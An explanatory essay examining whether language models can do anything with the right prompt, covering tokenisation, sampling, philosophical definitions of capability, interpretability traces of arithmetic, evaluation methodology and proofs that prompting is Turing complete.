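# Can a Language Model Do Anything with the Right Prompt? Reductive and Mechanistic Reasoning about AI Capabilities

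## The claim, and what a prompt does inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. People steer them with a prompt, the text a model receives before it writes anything, such as instructions, examples or a question. Rephrasing a question can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and many such experiences have led to the popular saying that a language model can do anything if someone prompts it correctly.

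The saying is reductive because it reduces the question of what a model can do to whether a suitable prompt exists. It leaves out how the model works, what its training contained and how often it gets things right. A common retort, that the model only predicts the next token and so cannot reason or do mathematics, is just as reductive. A mechanistic account of a model's abilities takes more work because it has to fit together architecture, training and measured performance. It starts with how the model processes a prompt.

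### From prompt to output

The prompt "So long and thanks for" is an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Software first splits it into tokens, usually by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains this method with a toy alphabet. In the string abcababc, the most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, but the alphabet has grown. The same procedure, run on a large body of internet text, turns about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

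The network replaces each token with a list of numbers learned in training and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, the layers include a step called attention that mixes information between positions, so the numbers at "for" depend on "thanks" and "so long". All this arithmetic uses the model's weights, which are numbers fixed during training. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 44 percent, "the" 33, "your" 15 and "that" 8.

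A sampling rule then picks one token. If z(w) is the score of token w, the usual formula is

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. A low T piles the probability onto the top few tokens, and a high T spreads it out. *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, illustrates how much the rule matters with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the likeliest token gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the whole distribution can give "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the likeliest tokens that together make up, say, 90 percent of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture". The prompt is the same each time.

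Software appends the chosen token to the text and sends the longer text through the network again. The network then calculates new probabilities for the token that follows "So long and thanks for all", and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it.

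### What a prompt can and cannot change

A prompt can greatly affect a model's output because it changes the input, and with it every intermediate number that the layers compute. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives the example "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", to which a model responds with 12. The two solved examples switch the model from ordinary addition to addition plus one without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning.

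A prompt can also change how much computation goes into an answer. If the model has to give its verdict in the first token, it gets a single pass through its layers (Reynolds and McDonell, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, 2021). Every token written before the verdict adds a pass, and *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one calculation.

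A prompt does not, however, change the model's weights, the number of layers in each pass, or the context window, which is the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once. No phrasing will supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the prompt and does not follow from what they contain. The way a model splits text into tokens also has lasting effects. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that Meta's Llama 3 reads numbers of up to three digits as one token, while the Qwen models read digit by digit. When they put spaces between the digits to force Llama to read them singly, its errors still did not take on the pattern they had found in Qwen's. The spaces changed the input but not the weights, which already held what Llama had learned to do with digits.

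How a model responds to a prompt also depends on which stages of training it has been through. A base model has learned only to predict text. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a column in The Argument, reports that the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued the prompt "who was the president in 1880" with made-up political history and never named a president. Post-training changes the weights further, using examples (fine-tuning) or rewards (reinforcement learning), after which a model answers the same prompt. A prompt that works well on one version of a model may therefore be useless on another.

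A model's success can also depend on chains of thought and scaffolds. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write these steps without being asked. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks, repeats calls or checks answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for instance, relies on Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. When such a system succeeds, the result comes from the model and the software together, and the prompt is one of several parts.

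### Three readings of "it can do anything"

The saying has at least three meanings, and people shift between them. It may mean that some prompt yields the right output once, that one prompt works reliably across a whole task, or that a person who does not already know the answer could find such a prompt. Multiplying two long numbers is enough to show that these meanings differ.

Getting the right product once is easy. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so any string that fits in the output has some chance of appearing if the software draws from the whole distribution. More practically, a user can put the product in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. Repeated attempts also help: if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A model that is right 5 percent of the time has about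 an 81 percent chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, measured this gap by giving models 50 problems of each kind and 32 attempts at each problem. A small DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion weights, added three-digit numbers in base 7 correctly on 8 percent of first attempts, but solved 98 percent of the problems at least once. On four-digit multiplication in base 7, a larger DeepSeek model solved none of the 50 problems on the first attempt and 26 percent within 32 attempts. Even with repeated attempts, the small model never correctly multiplied numbers with seven or more digits. Liu and colleagues note that this does not prove the task impossible for the model, since more attempts might have produced a correct answer.

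Whether a model succeeds reliably is a different and far more useful question. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, observe that a model may get 47 × 36 right and 89 × 67 wrong, though a person would call these the same task. They measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in a problem by the number of nonzero digits, so 47 × 36 scores 4 × 4 = 16. On their fitted curves for ordinary numerals, OpenAI's GPT-4o drops to 50 percent accuracy at a score of about 53 and its GPT-5.4 at about 69. For comparison, two four-digit numbers without zeros score 64. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a score of 100 and began to make them only near 360, when multiplying two ten-digit numbers, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the others. If capability means what a model does reliably under stated conditions, we can say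 whether a model can multiply only after specifying the model, the number of digits and the number of tokens.

A prompt can also work on the cases that inspired it and cause errors on others. Ernest Davis of New York University tested a prompt meant to make GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, reply "Yo be real" to nonsense questions. His version also allowed the reply "I don't know". With it, GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. When he ran a subset of the questions with the original wording, GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know". Someone who had seen only its replies to a few well-chosen nonsense questions would have thought the problem was solved.

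The third meaning excludes prompts that supply the answer. Someone who pastes the product into the prompt has already done the multiplication. It also excludes subtler help, such as picking the one correct output from 32, because the person picking has to know which one is correct. Liu and colleagues could count successes because they had the reference answers. Reynolds and McDonell mention that in early demonstrations of GPT-3 solving mathematics problems step by step, a human was interactively guiding it through the procedure. That makes it hard to tell how much of the mathematics GPT-3 did.

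A fair reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A calculator can check a product, and Lean can check a proof that no one had found before. Where such a check exists, one success in 32 attempts is useful, because software can discard the other 31. But then the reliable results come from a model inside a scaffold that allows retries, so the claim is about the whole system rather than the prompt. For a legal opinion or a medical judgement there may be no such check, and the user can only hope that the first answer is right.

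### Where the claim came from

The idea took hold in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI gave outsiders access to GPT-3. The writer Arram Sabeti argued in a blog post, *GPT-3* (2020), that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) made a similar point on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, another prompt or other sampling settings had eventually worked.

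This caution is logically sound, since one failed prompt leaves open whether another would succeed. The popular saying depends on the further conclusion that another *would* succeed, which does not follow. Anyone who draws that conclusion has no way to find out that they are wrong, because they will blame every failure on the prompter instead of the model.

Reynolds and McDonell proposed a theory of the practice a few months later. They described prompting as "programming in natural language", and their main evidence was a translation test. OpenAI had asked GPT-3 to translate French into English without showing it any examples, and a version with about 13 billion weights had scored 22.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Reynolds and McDonell replaced OpenAI's prompt with only two labels, "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it, and scored 33.3. The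 exact gain is a little uncertain because they had to infer the model's size, and their own rerun of OpenAI's prompt scored only 18.7. The gain is large on either comparison, though, and their prompt also beat the 27.9 that they got with ten examples in OpenAI's format.

Reynolds and McDonell explained the low scores by noting that GPT-3 often had not translated at all, and had instead written another French sentence or a row of underscores. The better prompt made it clear that the task was translation. They concluded that examples in a prompt often serve to locate a task that the model has already learned. This is a strong argument for trying more than one prompt before declaring a failure. It is also an argument against the claim that a model can do "anything", since a prompt can only locate what the model learned in training. They called the labour of designing a prompt for each type of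 task the method's greatest limitation. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was asked to work out f(f(3)) in steps, where f(x) is x times x. It wrote the steps as requested but arrived at 27 instead of 81.

The best argument for the claim is historical. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that people first found nearly every major ability of language models by prompting. Few-shot learning appeared unexpectedly as models grew larger. People first elicited chain of thought by including examples of written reasoning in the prompt, and soon afterwards by adding a few words to the question. Developers built it into training only later. Testers who tried only one format would have missed both abilities and confidently reported that models lacked them. Anyone who reports a failure today should consider that a different prompt might have succeeded.

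Holtzman and Tan acknowledge that not every discovery of this sort holds up. They recall that early experiments with GPT-4 suggested a range of striking new abilities, and that McCoy and colleagues later showed some of them to be narrower than they looked. GPT-4 could decode a simple shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding with the same cipher. Researchers needed more prompting to find this limit. Prompts are a good way to discover what a model might be able to do and, when used systematically, to find where the ability stops.

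### "It only predicts the next token"

The opposite shortcut is to infer a language model's limits from its mechanics. In The Atlantic in June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper described language models as making "statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and concluded that they do not and will not understand anything. Others use the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words.

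A training objective scores a network's outputs but doesn't specify how the network computes them. To predict the text after "89 × 67 =", for example, a network could memorise the products of small numbers. But there are 8.1 million ways to pair a three-digit number with a four-digit one, and the count grows a hundredfold with each digit added to both numbers. Past some point, a network can predict such text well only by computing something that works like multiplication. Whether training produces such a procedure is an empirical question that can't be answered just by saying that the network predicts the next token.

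Small models seem to be partly able to multiply without writing out steps. Bolton and colleagues gave five of them nearly 17,000 multiplications with no room for written steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56 percent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance. Errors this structured suggest that the model is doing a computation that partly works. Earlier studies they review found that models internally represent numbers along waves or on a helix, and add by combining two helices. The training objective didn't specify this method, but models learned it because it helped them predict text.

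The altered addition problem, where 8 + 3 gives 12, refutes a cruder version of the argument, in which the model merely repeats common sequences. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out that the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11, so such a model would have got the problem wrong. A sceptic can reply that 12 is the most likely next token given the two examples in the prompt. That is true, but in that sense "predicts the next token" only describes the output format and doesn't rule anything out.

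The dispute over post-training is similar. The column in The Argument replies to Harper that today's chatbots are no longer simply next-token predictors, because later training has taught them to follow instructions and to favour answers their makers approve of. One reader objected that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions, and that almost all the information was already in the base model. The reader is right that a post-trained model still picks one token at a time from a set of probabilities. How much later training adds is a real question, but neither side's answer would show that a language model can't do some task.

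More careful arguments from mechanics have also run into trouble. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues reject the parrot picture and propose that models extrapolate from their training data, with the prompt directing which part of the data they draw on. In May 2025 they inferred from this that models could explain and classify but could not apply a generalisation to truly new material. Their evidence was that GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block-stacking puzzles, but almost none after the experimenters replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones.

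A year later, that limit looked much less certain. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, an open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned as a human would, and that humans do not use Lean. Bolton and colleagues note that OpenAI followed in September with a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. One can still call these results extrapolation from training data, but if extrapolation reaches that far, calling them that no longer implies a limit on what models can do.

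Researchers still dispute how the models do it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning, and that their written steps may be closer to mumbling than to an argument. His laboratory found that swapping a model's correct steps for incorrect or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Neither he nor Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute denies the models' results, but she worries that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, which matters mainly when nobody can check the proof.

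## When a right answer shows a capability: the "answer 57" example

A model can get even a simple sum right for the wrong reasons. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine telling a chatbot, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The chatbot correctly answers 57, but this is no evidence of whether it can add, since it would presumably have given the same answer to 23 + 35.

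### The saying as a definition

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin use the example to argue against what they call the orthodox analysis, the view that a model can do X if and only if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They think that most people who build and test models hold this view, usually without spelling it out.

To apply the definition, a tester must first decide what counts as doing X. If X is adding two-digit numbers, each test question is a pair of numbers, and an answer succeeds if it equals their sum. The model is the network and its weights. The background conditions are everything else that affects the output, such as the temperature, the sampling rule, how software splits text into tokens and, above all, the prompting strategy. A prompting strategy is any rule for turning a test question into a prompt. The simplest turns the pair (23, 34) into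 "What is 23 + 34?"

This definition formalises the popular saying and widens "some prompt" to "some set of background conditions". Requiring reliability is an improvement because it rules out the original 57 prompt, which gives the right answer only when the numbers add up to 57. But the definition still allows any prompting strategy, including one where the tester works out each sum beforehand and writes that number into the instruction instead of 57. A model that only follows the instruction would then get every sum right.

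The same trick works for any task whose answer fits into a prompt. For every theorem with a short enough proof, there is a prompt that contains the proof and an instruction to copy it, even if nobody has found the proof yet. Under the orthodox analysis, any model that copies text reliably can therefore prove all these theorems. So it is almost true under this definition that a language model can do anything with the right prompt, but only because copying an answer from the prompt counts as doing the task.

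### What a definition of capability has to get right

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for a better definition: reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence. To show why reliability matters, they imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws every token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any string, including a proof, a sonnet or the number 57. But with a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, its chance of producing any particular ten-token string is 1 in 10^40, so the mere possibility that it produces a sonnet doesn't show that it can write poetry. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. A single instance of hate speech, for example, may be cause for concern.

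The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin's example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room Kevin will make mistakes, but he still has the ability. Similarly, when a tester adds worked examples to a prompt or changes the sampling rule, a model's score can rise a lot while its weights stay the same, as happened when Reynolds and McDonell replaced OpenAI's translation prompt. A large part of the orthodox analysis's appeal is that it handles such cases well, because failure under one set of conditions doesn't rule out success under others.

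Its weakness is coincidence, since Kevin could sort a whole collection without a mistake and still have no eye for forgeries. He may have seen these very vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Language models do both. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early Google model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. That rule wrongly implies that if the lawyer thanked the judge, the judge thanked the lawyer. BERT's scores fell on questions designed to defeat the rules. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of causes and effects that they were using to test causal reasoning.

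### Telling an attempt from a coincidence

Philosophers have long suggested that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, outputs that are best explained as directed at doing X reliably succeed. For short, they say that a model producing such an output "tries" to do X, but they do not mean that it has a will or intentions.

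They also propose a behavioural test for trying. The output has to change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For addition, the numbers matter but the wording of the question doesn't.

If a model answers the plain prompt "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, changing 23 to 24 will change its answer, but writing "plus" instead of the plus sign won't. The 57 prompt fails the first check because the answer stays at 57 whatever the numbers are. Harding and Sharadin's other trick prompt instructs the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question. If the model happens to output 57, the second check should expose the trick, because rewording the question will probably change the answer. The tester should reword it several times, though, because a random number from 50 to 60 will match the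 previous one about one time in eleven. If the software always picks the most likely token, the "random" number may never change, and the prompt then fails the first check instead.

A tester can also check the rival explanation by changing the 57 in the instruction to 62. If the model is just repeating that number, it should answer 62. Harding and Sharadin describe what they would expect from these changes but did not test them, though anyone with a chatbot can easily do so.

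An attempt can fail, so Harding and Sharadin tell testers to put many questions to a model under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that were not attempts, and measure how often the rest are right. But if only 40 of 100 answers count as attempts and 38 of those are correct, the model succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts while solving only 38 percent of the problems. A model that never attempts a task never fails at it, so it would count as able under a literal reading of the definition. Harding and Sharadin respond that a high success rate is weak evidence when a model rarely attempts the task, and that testers should often report how frequently it does.

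They discuss one version of this problem, in which safety training is so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. We would probably say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some course of action be practically available to the model and would lead to success. They measure availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. This seems sensible, but it makes what a model is likely to write part of the definition of what it can do.

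### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A network could pass both checks in the behavioural test by memorising all the sums, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because the table would be useless for new cases. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient. They say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would seem fair to say that he could detect forgeries. The two views are compatible if we specify which numbers the claim of competence covers. A complete table is enough for adding two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. We can find out whether a model has such a table by testing it on larger numbers or looking inside it.

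Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table for single digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

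When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for calculating. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of what it can do. The school method works for numbers of any length, but nothing in the trace shows that the model used it.

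The model also used the last-digit table in text without a plus sign. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the table helped it predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this part of the calculation with the part used for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model had memorised a small table and was using it as one part of a more general procedure, which is good evidence that it does more than recall complete sums.

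Other models use other methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced addition in three mid-sized models to the helix-shaped representations of numbers that Bolton and colleagues mention. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looked at how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Here, too, the model uses the same addition mechanism for questions that look quite different.

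*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to Anthropic's study, explains that researchers read the steps in these traces off a "replacement model", whose components approximate parts of the original network and are easier to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The *Polymer* experiment is stronger evidence than a trace alone, because the researchers changed one component and the answer changed as they had predicted. But it doesn't show whether the model could add twenty-digit numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", each covering a narrow pattern of numbers. With enough heuristics, a model may get every sum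 in a test right and still fail on sums outside it.

The strangeness of these methods, however, shouldn't count against the models. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the mistake of treating any departure from the human way of solving a problem as proof that a model can't really solve it. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. Estimating the size of a sum and looking up its last digit is an odd way to add, but it would be a good one if it worked for all numbers.

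### Failures can mislead too

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are alert to the danger of giving a model too much credit, but much less alert to the opposite danger of concluding from a failure that the model lacks the ability. They compare this mistake to failing a student who knew the material but panicked in the exam.

To test a model's grammar, a tester can show it two sentences, "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and ask which is better, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Hu and Frank tried both methods and found that comparing probabilities gave different and often better results. Answering the question also requires the ability to judge sentences on request, which a model may lack even if it keeps track of grammar.

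Comparisons between language models and people can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen later pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

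A model may also need more computation to reach the right answer. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state over many rounds before it writes anything. One test sentence described someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights and wording, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

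Sometimes something inside the network keeps a model from using a skill it has. Researchers trained small models on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The models developed a general method, but leftover memorised answers interfered with it until later in training. Developers can also deliberately train a model not to show a skill in response to ordinary prompts.

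This reasoning could be used to excuse any failure, much as "your prompt didn't work" can, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions. The obstacle must lower the model's performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. The first condition is easy to test by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the score goes up, but it can be very hard to settle whether the obstacle is conceptually separate from the ability.

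A dispute about letter puzzles shows why. Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible. But people who solve the shuffled puzzle also have to keep track of positions, which is arguably part of applying the analogy. If every step that a model gets wrong counts as a separate skill, no result could show that the model lacks the ability being tested.

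### When the prompt contains the method

Harding and Sharadin's own definition still uses the phrase "some set of background conditions", so the tester can choose any prompt. Changing the numbers in the finished prompt while leaving the instruction alone solves the problem of prompts that contain the answer, but prompts that contain the *method* are harder to deal with.

Suppose a model fails to add eight-digit numbers when asked directly, but succeeds when the prompt explains column addition step by step. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the tester rewords the question, so it passes both checks, and by the definition it can add eight-digit numbers. A critic might object that whoever wrote the prompt supplied the hard part. One could test this by changing the method so that it is wrong, for example by telling the model to carry a 2 instead of a 1. If the model then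 makes exactly the errors that the altered method would produce, it is following instructions.

But following instructions for addition may be a way of adding, just as following a recipe is a way of baking a cake. The definition depends on which explanation of the output is best, and "it is adding" and "it is following the steps" both seem to be good ones here. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that more evidence may have to come from inside the model.

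If following a method given in the prompt counts as being able to do a task, then a model that could follow any written procedure without error could do every task for which somebody knows a procedure. For those tasks, the saying that a language model can do anything with the right prompt would be nearly true, and in a more interesting sense than before, because the author of the prompt would need to know only the method and not the answer. The saying still wouldn't cover problems that nobody knows how to solve. This reasoning also assumes that the model can follow long instructions without slips, a capability that itself needs testing.

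Scaffolds raise the same difficulty. If the background conditions can include a calculator, then any model that correctly passes numbers to it can add twenty-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin consider the boundary between a model and its surroundings largely a matter of convention. They suggest that whatever stays fixed in every test of a model should count as part of it, and they say that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. Under this rule, two laboratories could disagree about whether the same weights can add just because one always tests them with a calculator and the other doesn't.

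It seems clearer to specify which system a capability claim is about. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, which van Duijn and colleagues discuss, adding explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Adding a component can also take an ability away from the system. A perfect content filter would prevent a chatbot from ever showing a user hate speech, although the model behind the filter could still write it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) turns Harding and Sharadin's distinction into a practical checklist. Under this checklist, evaluators identify the model by details such as its name, version and architecture, and separately describe the test's settings, tools and token budget.

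### Best wording or average wording

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, go a step further and argue that evaluators should also state their theory of capability. Every test score depends on one, they say, even if nobody mentions it. The usual practice of reporting the percentage of correct answers treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, which many school and university entrance tests use, does not. In its most common form, the probability of a correct answer to question i is

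P(correct) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Other theories replace the single ability θ with a set of skills, and may let some skills depend on others.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same results, from seven open models on eight tasks. Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks received a lower ability score on the one about sarcasm, because its questions were easier. The results from the two theories based on skills differed more. The models had done badly at recommending films and judging causes, and better at spotting sarcasm. Under one theory, the bad film recommendations had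 to be explained by poor social reasoning. The other theory included a separate skill for knowledge of the world, which accounted for many of the errors, so its estimates of the models' social reasoning were markedly higher.

Their remedy is an Evaluation Card that records what a higher score means, which skills the questions are meant to require, which conditions vary or stay fixed, and whether the conclusions hold up under other theories. They consider the objection that developers need quick, rough benchmarks and can tolerate some ambiguity. They reply that stating the assumptions need not slow anyone down and helps when other people later use the scores for another purpose. The reply is convincing for the first three items, which take a few sentences to write, but repeating an analysis under other theories is more work.

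The card would also show where Jo and Wilson disagree with Harding and Sharadin. Harding and Sharadin want testers to find the conditions in which each model does best, even if that means a special prompt for each one. They criticise HELM, a widely used set of tests, for treating prompts as part of the user's behaviour and so giving every model the same ones. Jo and Wilson instead define capability as an average over the ways people might naturally phrase a question. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of a set of problems right with one wording and 30 percent with each of four others. It would score 90 percent by Harding and Sharadin's standard. If all five wordings are equally common, it would score 42 percent by Jo and Wilson's, which is what a user who doesn't know the best wording should expect.

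## Proofs about what prompts can and cannot make a transformer compute

A model that could follow any written procedure without error would come close to justifying the saying that a language model can do anything with the right prompt. Computer scientists have proved that prompting can, in a precise sense, turn a transformer into such a model. Others have proved that prompts have limits, some of which apply to every transformer. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the model, the length of the prompt and the time available.

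### Turing completeness

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that calculates in small steps. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. At any moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. Each rule specifies, for one state and one symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

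*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) gives an eleven-rule machine that checks whether brackets balance. It moves right until it reaches a closing bracket, replaces it with a star, moves left to the nearest opening bracket, replaces that with a star too, and starts again. If any bracket lacks a partner, the machine ends in a state that means "false".

Turing showed that a single universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine step by step, using a description of that machine written on its tape. Computer scientists call a system Turing complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can compute. A Turing-complete system can therefore compute anything computable, given the right program and enough time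 and memory. Most programming languages are Turing complete.

Even so, some problems are not computable. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. No prompt can make a language model do this either, unless the model can do something no procedure can.

### A transformer that runs the program in its prompt

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing complete. They designed a single transformer of fixed size and showed that, for every computable function, some prompt makes it compute that function on every input.

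The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold only 0 or 1. The machine can move either head, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the cell under a head, or stop. Each bit of the input takes up two cells, a 1 followed by the bit itself, so that the machine can tell a 0 in the input from an empty cell. Ten of these instructions are enough to flip every bit of an input of any length:

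| No. | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A!9 | If the cell under head A holds 0, jump to instruction 9 |
| 1 | AR | Move head A one cell to the right |
| 2 | A?5 | If the cell holds 1, jump to instruction 5 |
| 3 | A1 | Write 1 |
| 4 | A?6 | Jump to instruction 6 (the cell now always holds 1) |
| 5 | A0 | Write 0 |
| 6 | AR | Move head A one cell to the right |
| 7 | A!0 | If the cell holds 0, jump back to instruction 0 |
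| 8 | A?0 | If the cell holds 1, jump back to instruction 0 |
| 9 | # | Stop |

The transformer's vocabulary has only 23 tokens, so it can't include a separate token for every possible jump. Instead, the prompt spells out the distance of each jump. For example, instruction 2 becomes the token "A?", three plus signs and an end marker.

The transformer has no tapes either, so it writes down each step in a chain of thought and uses this record to work out where each head is and what the cell under it holds. If the input is a single 1, the transformer writes a slash (no jump), then AR, then a code for "jump three forward", then A0, and so on until it reaches the stop instruction and writes out the answer, 0. It needs these written steps because a transformer of fixed size cannot do all this in a single pass.

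In this result, the transformer carries out the computation rather than copying an answer from the prompt, as it does in the "output 57" trick. Qiu and colleagues point out that a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs, and that a finite network cannot have memorised infinitely many functions. The software that converts the input and output also runs too briefly to do the computation.

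However, the proof assumes, among other things, that the designer sets the transformer's weights by hand. It gives no reason to think that training on text would produce such weights, so the result applies to one purpose-built network and not to GPT or Claude.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. The transformer compares similarity scores to find the right place in its record. The proof guarantees only that the right score beats the wrong ones by a margin on the order of 1/L⁵, where L is the length of the text. After 1,000 tokens that margin could be about 10⁻¹⁵, while the 16-bit numbers common in language models have only two or three significant digits. The number of digits required grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length, but it has no upper limit.

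Other designs are less sensitive to rounding. Bates wrote software that converts any Turing machine into network weights without training, using either of two designs. One is a transformer that stores everything as zeros and ones and makes no rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The other packs a stack of symbols into one fraction. In one version, removing a symbol multiplies the rounding error by 40, and the network becomes unreliable after about eight removals. Bates also cites a proof by Li and Wang that transformers can be Turing complete with a fixed number of digits if the context window is long enough.

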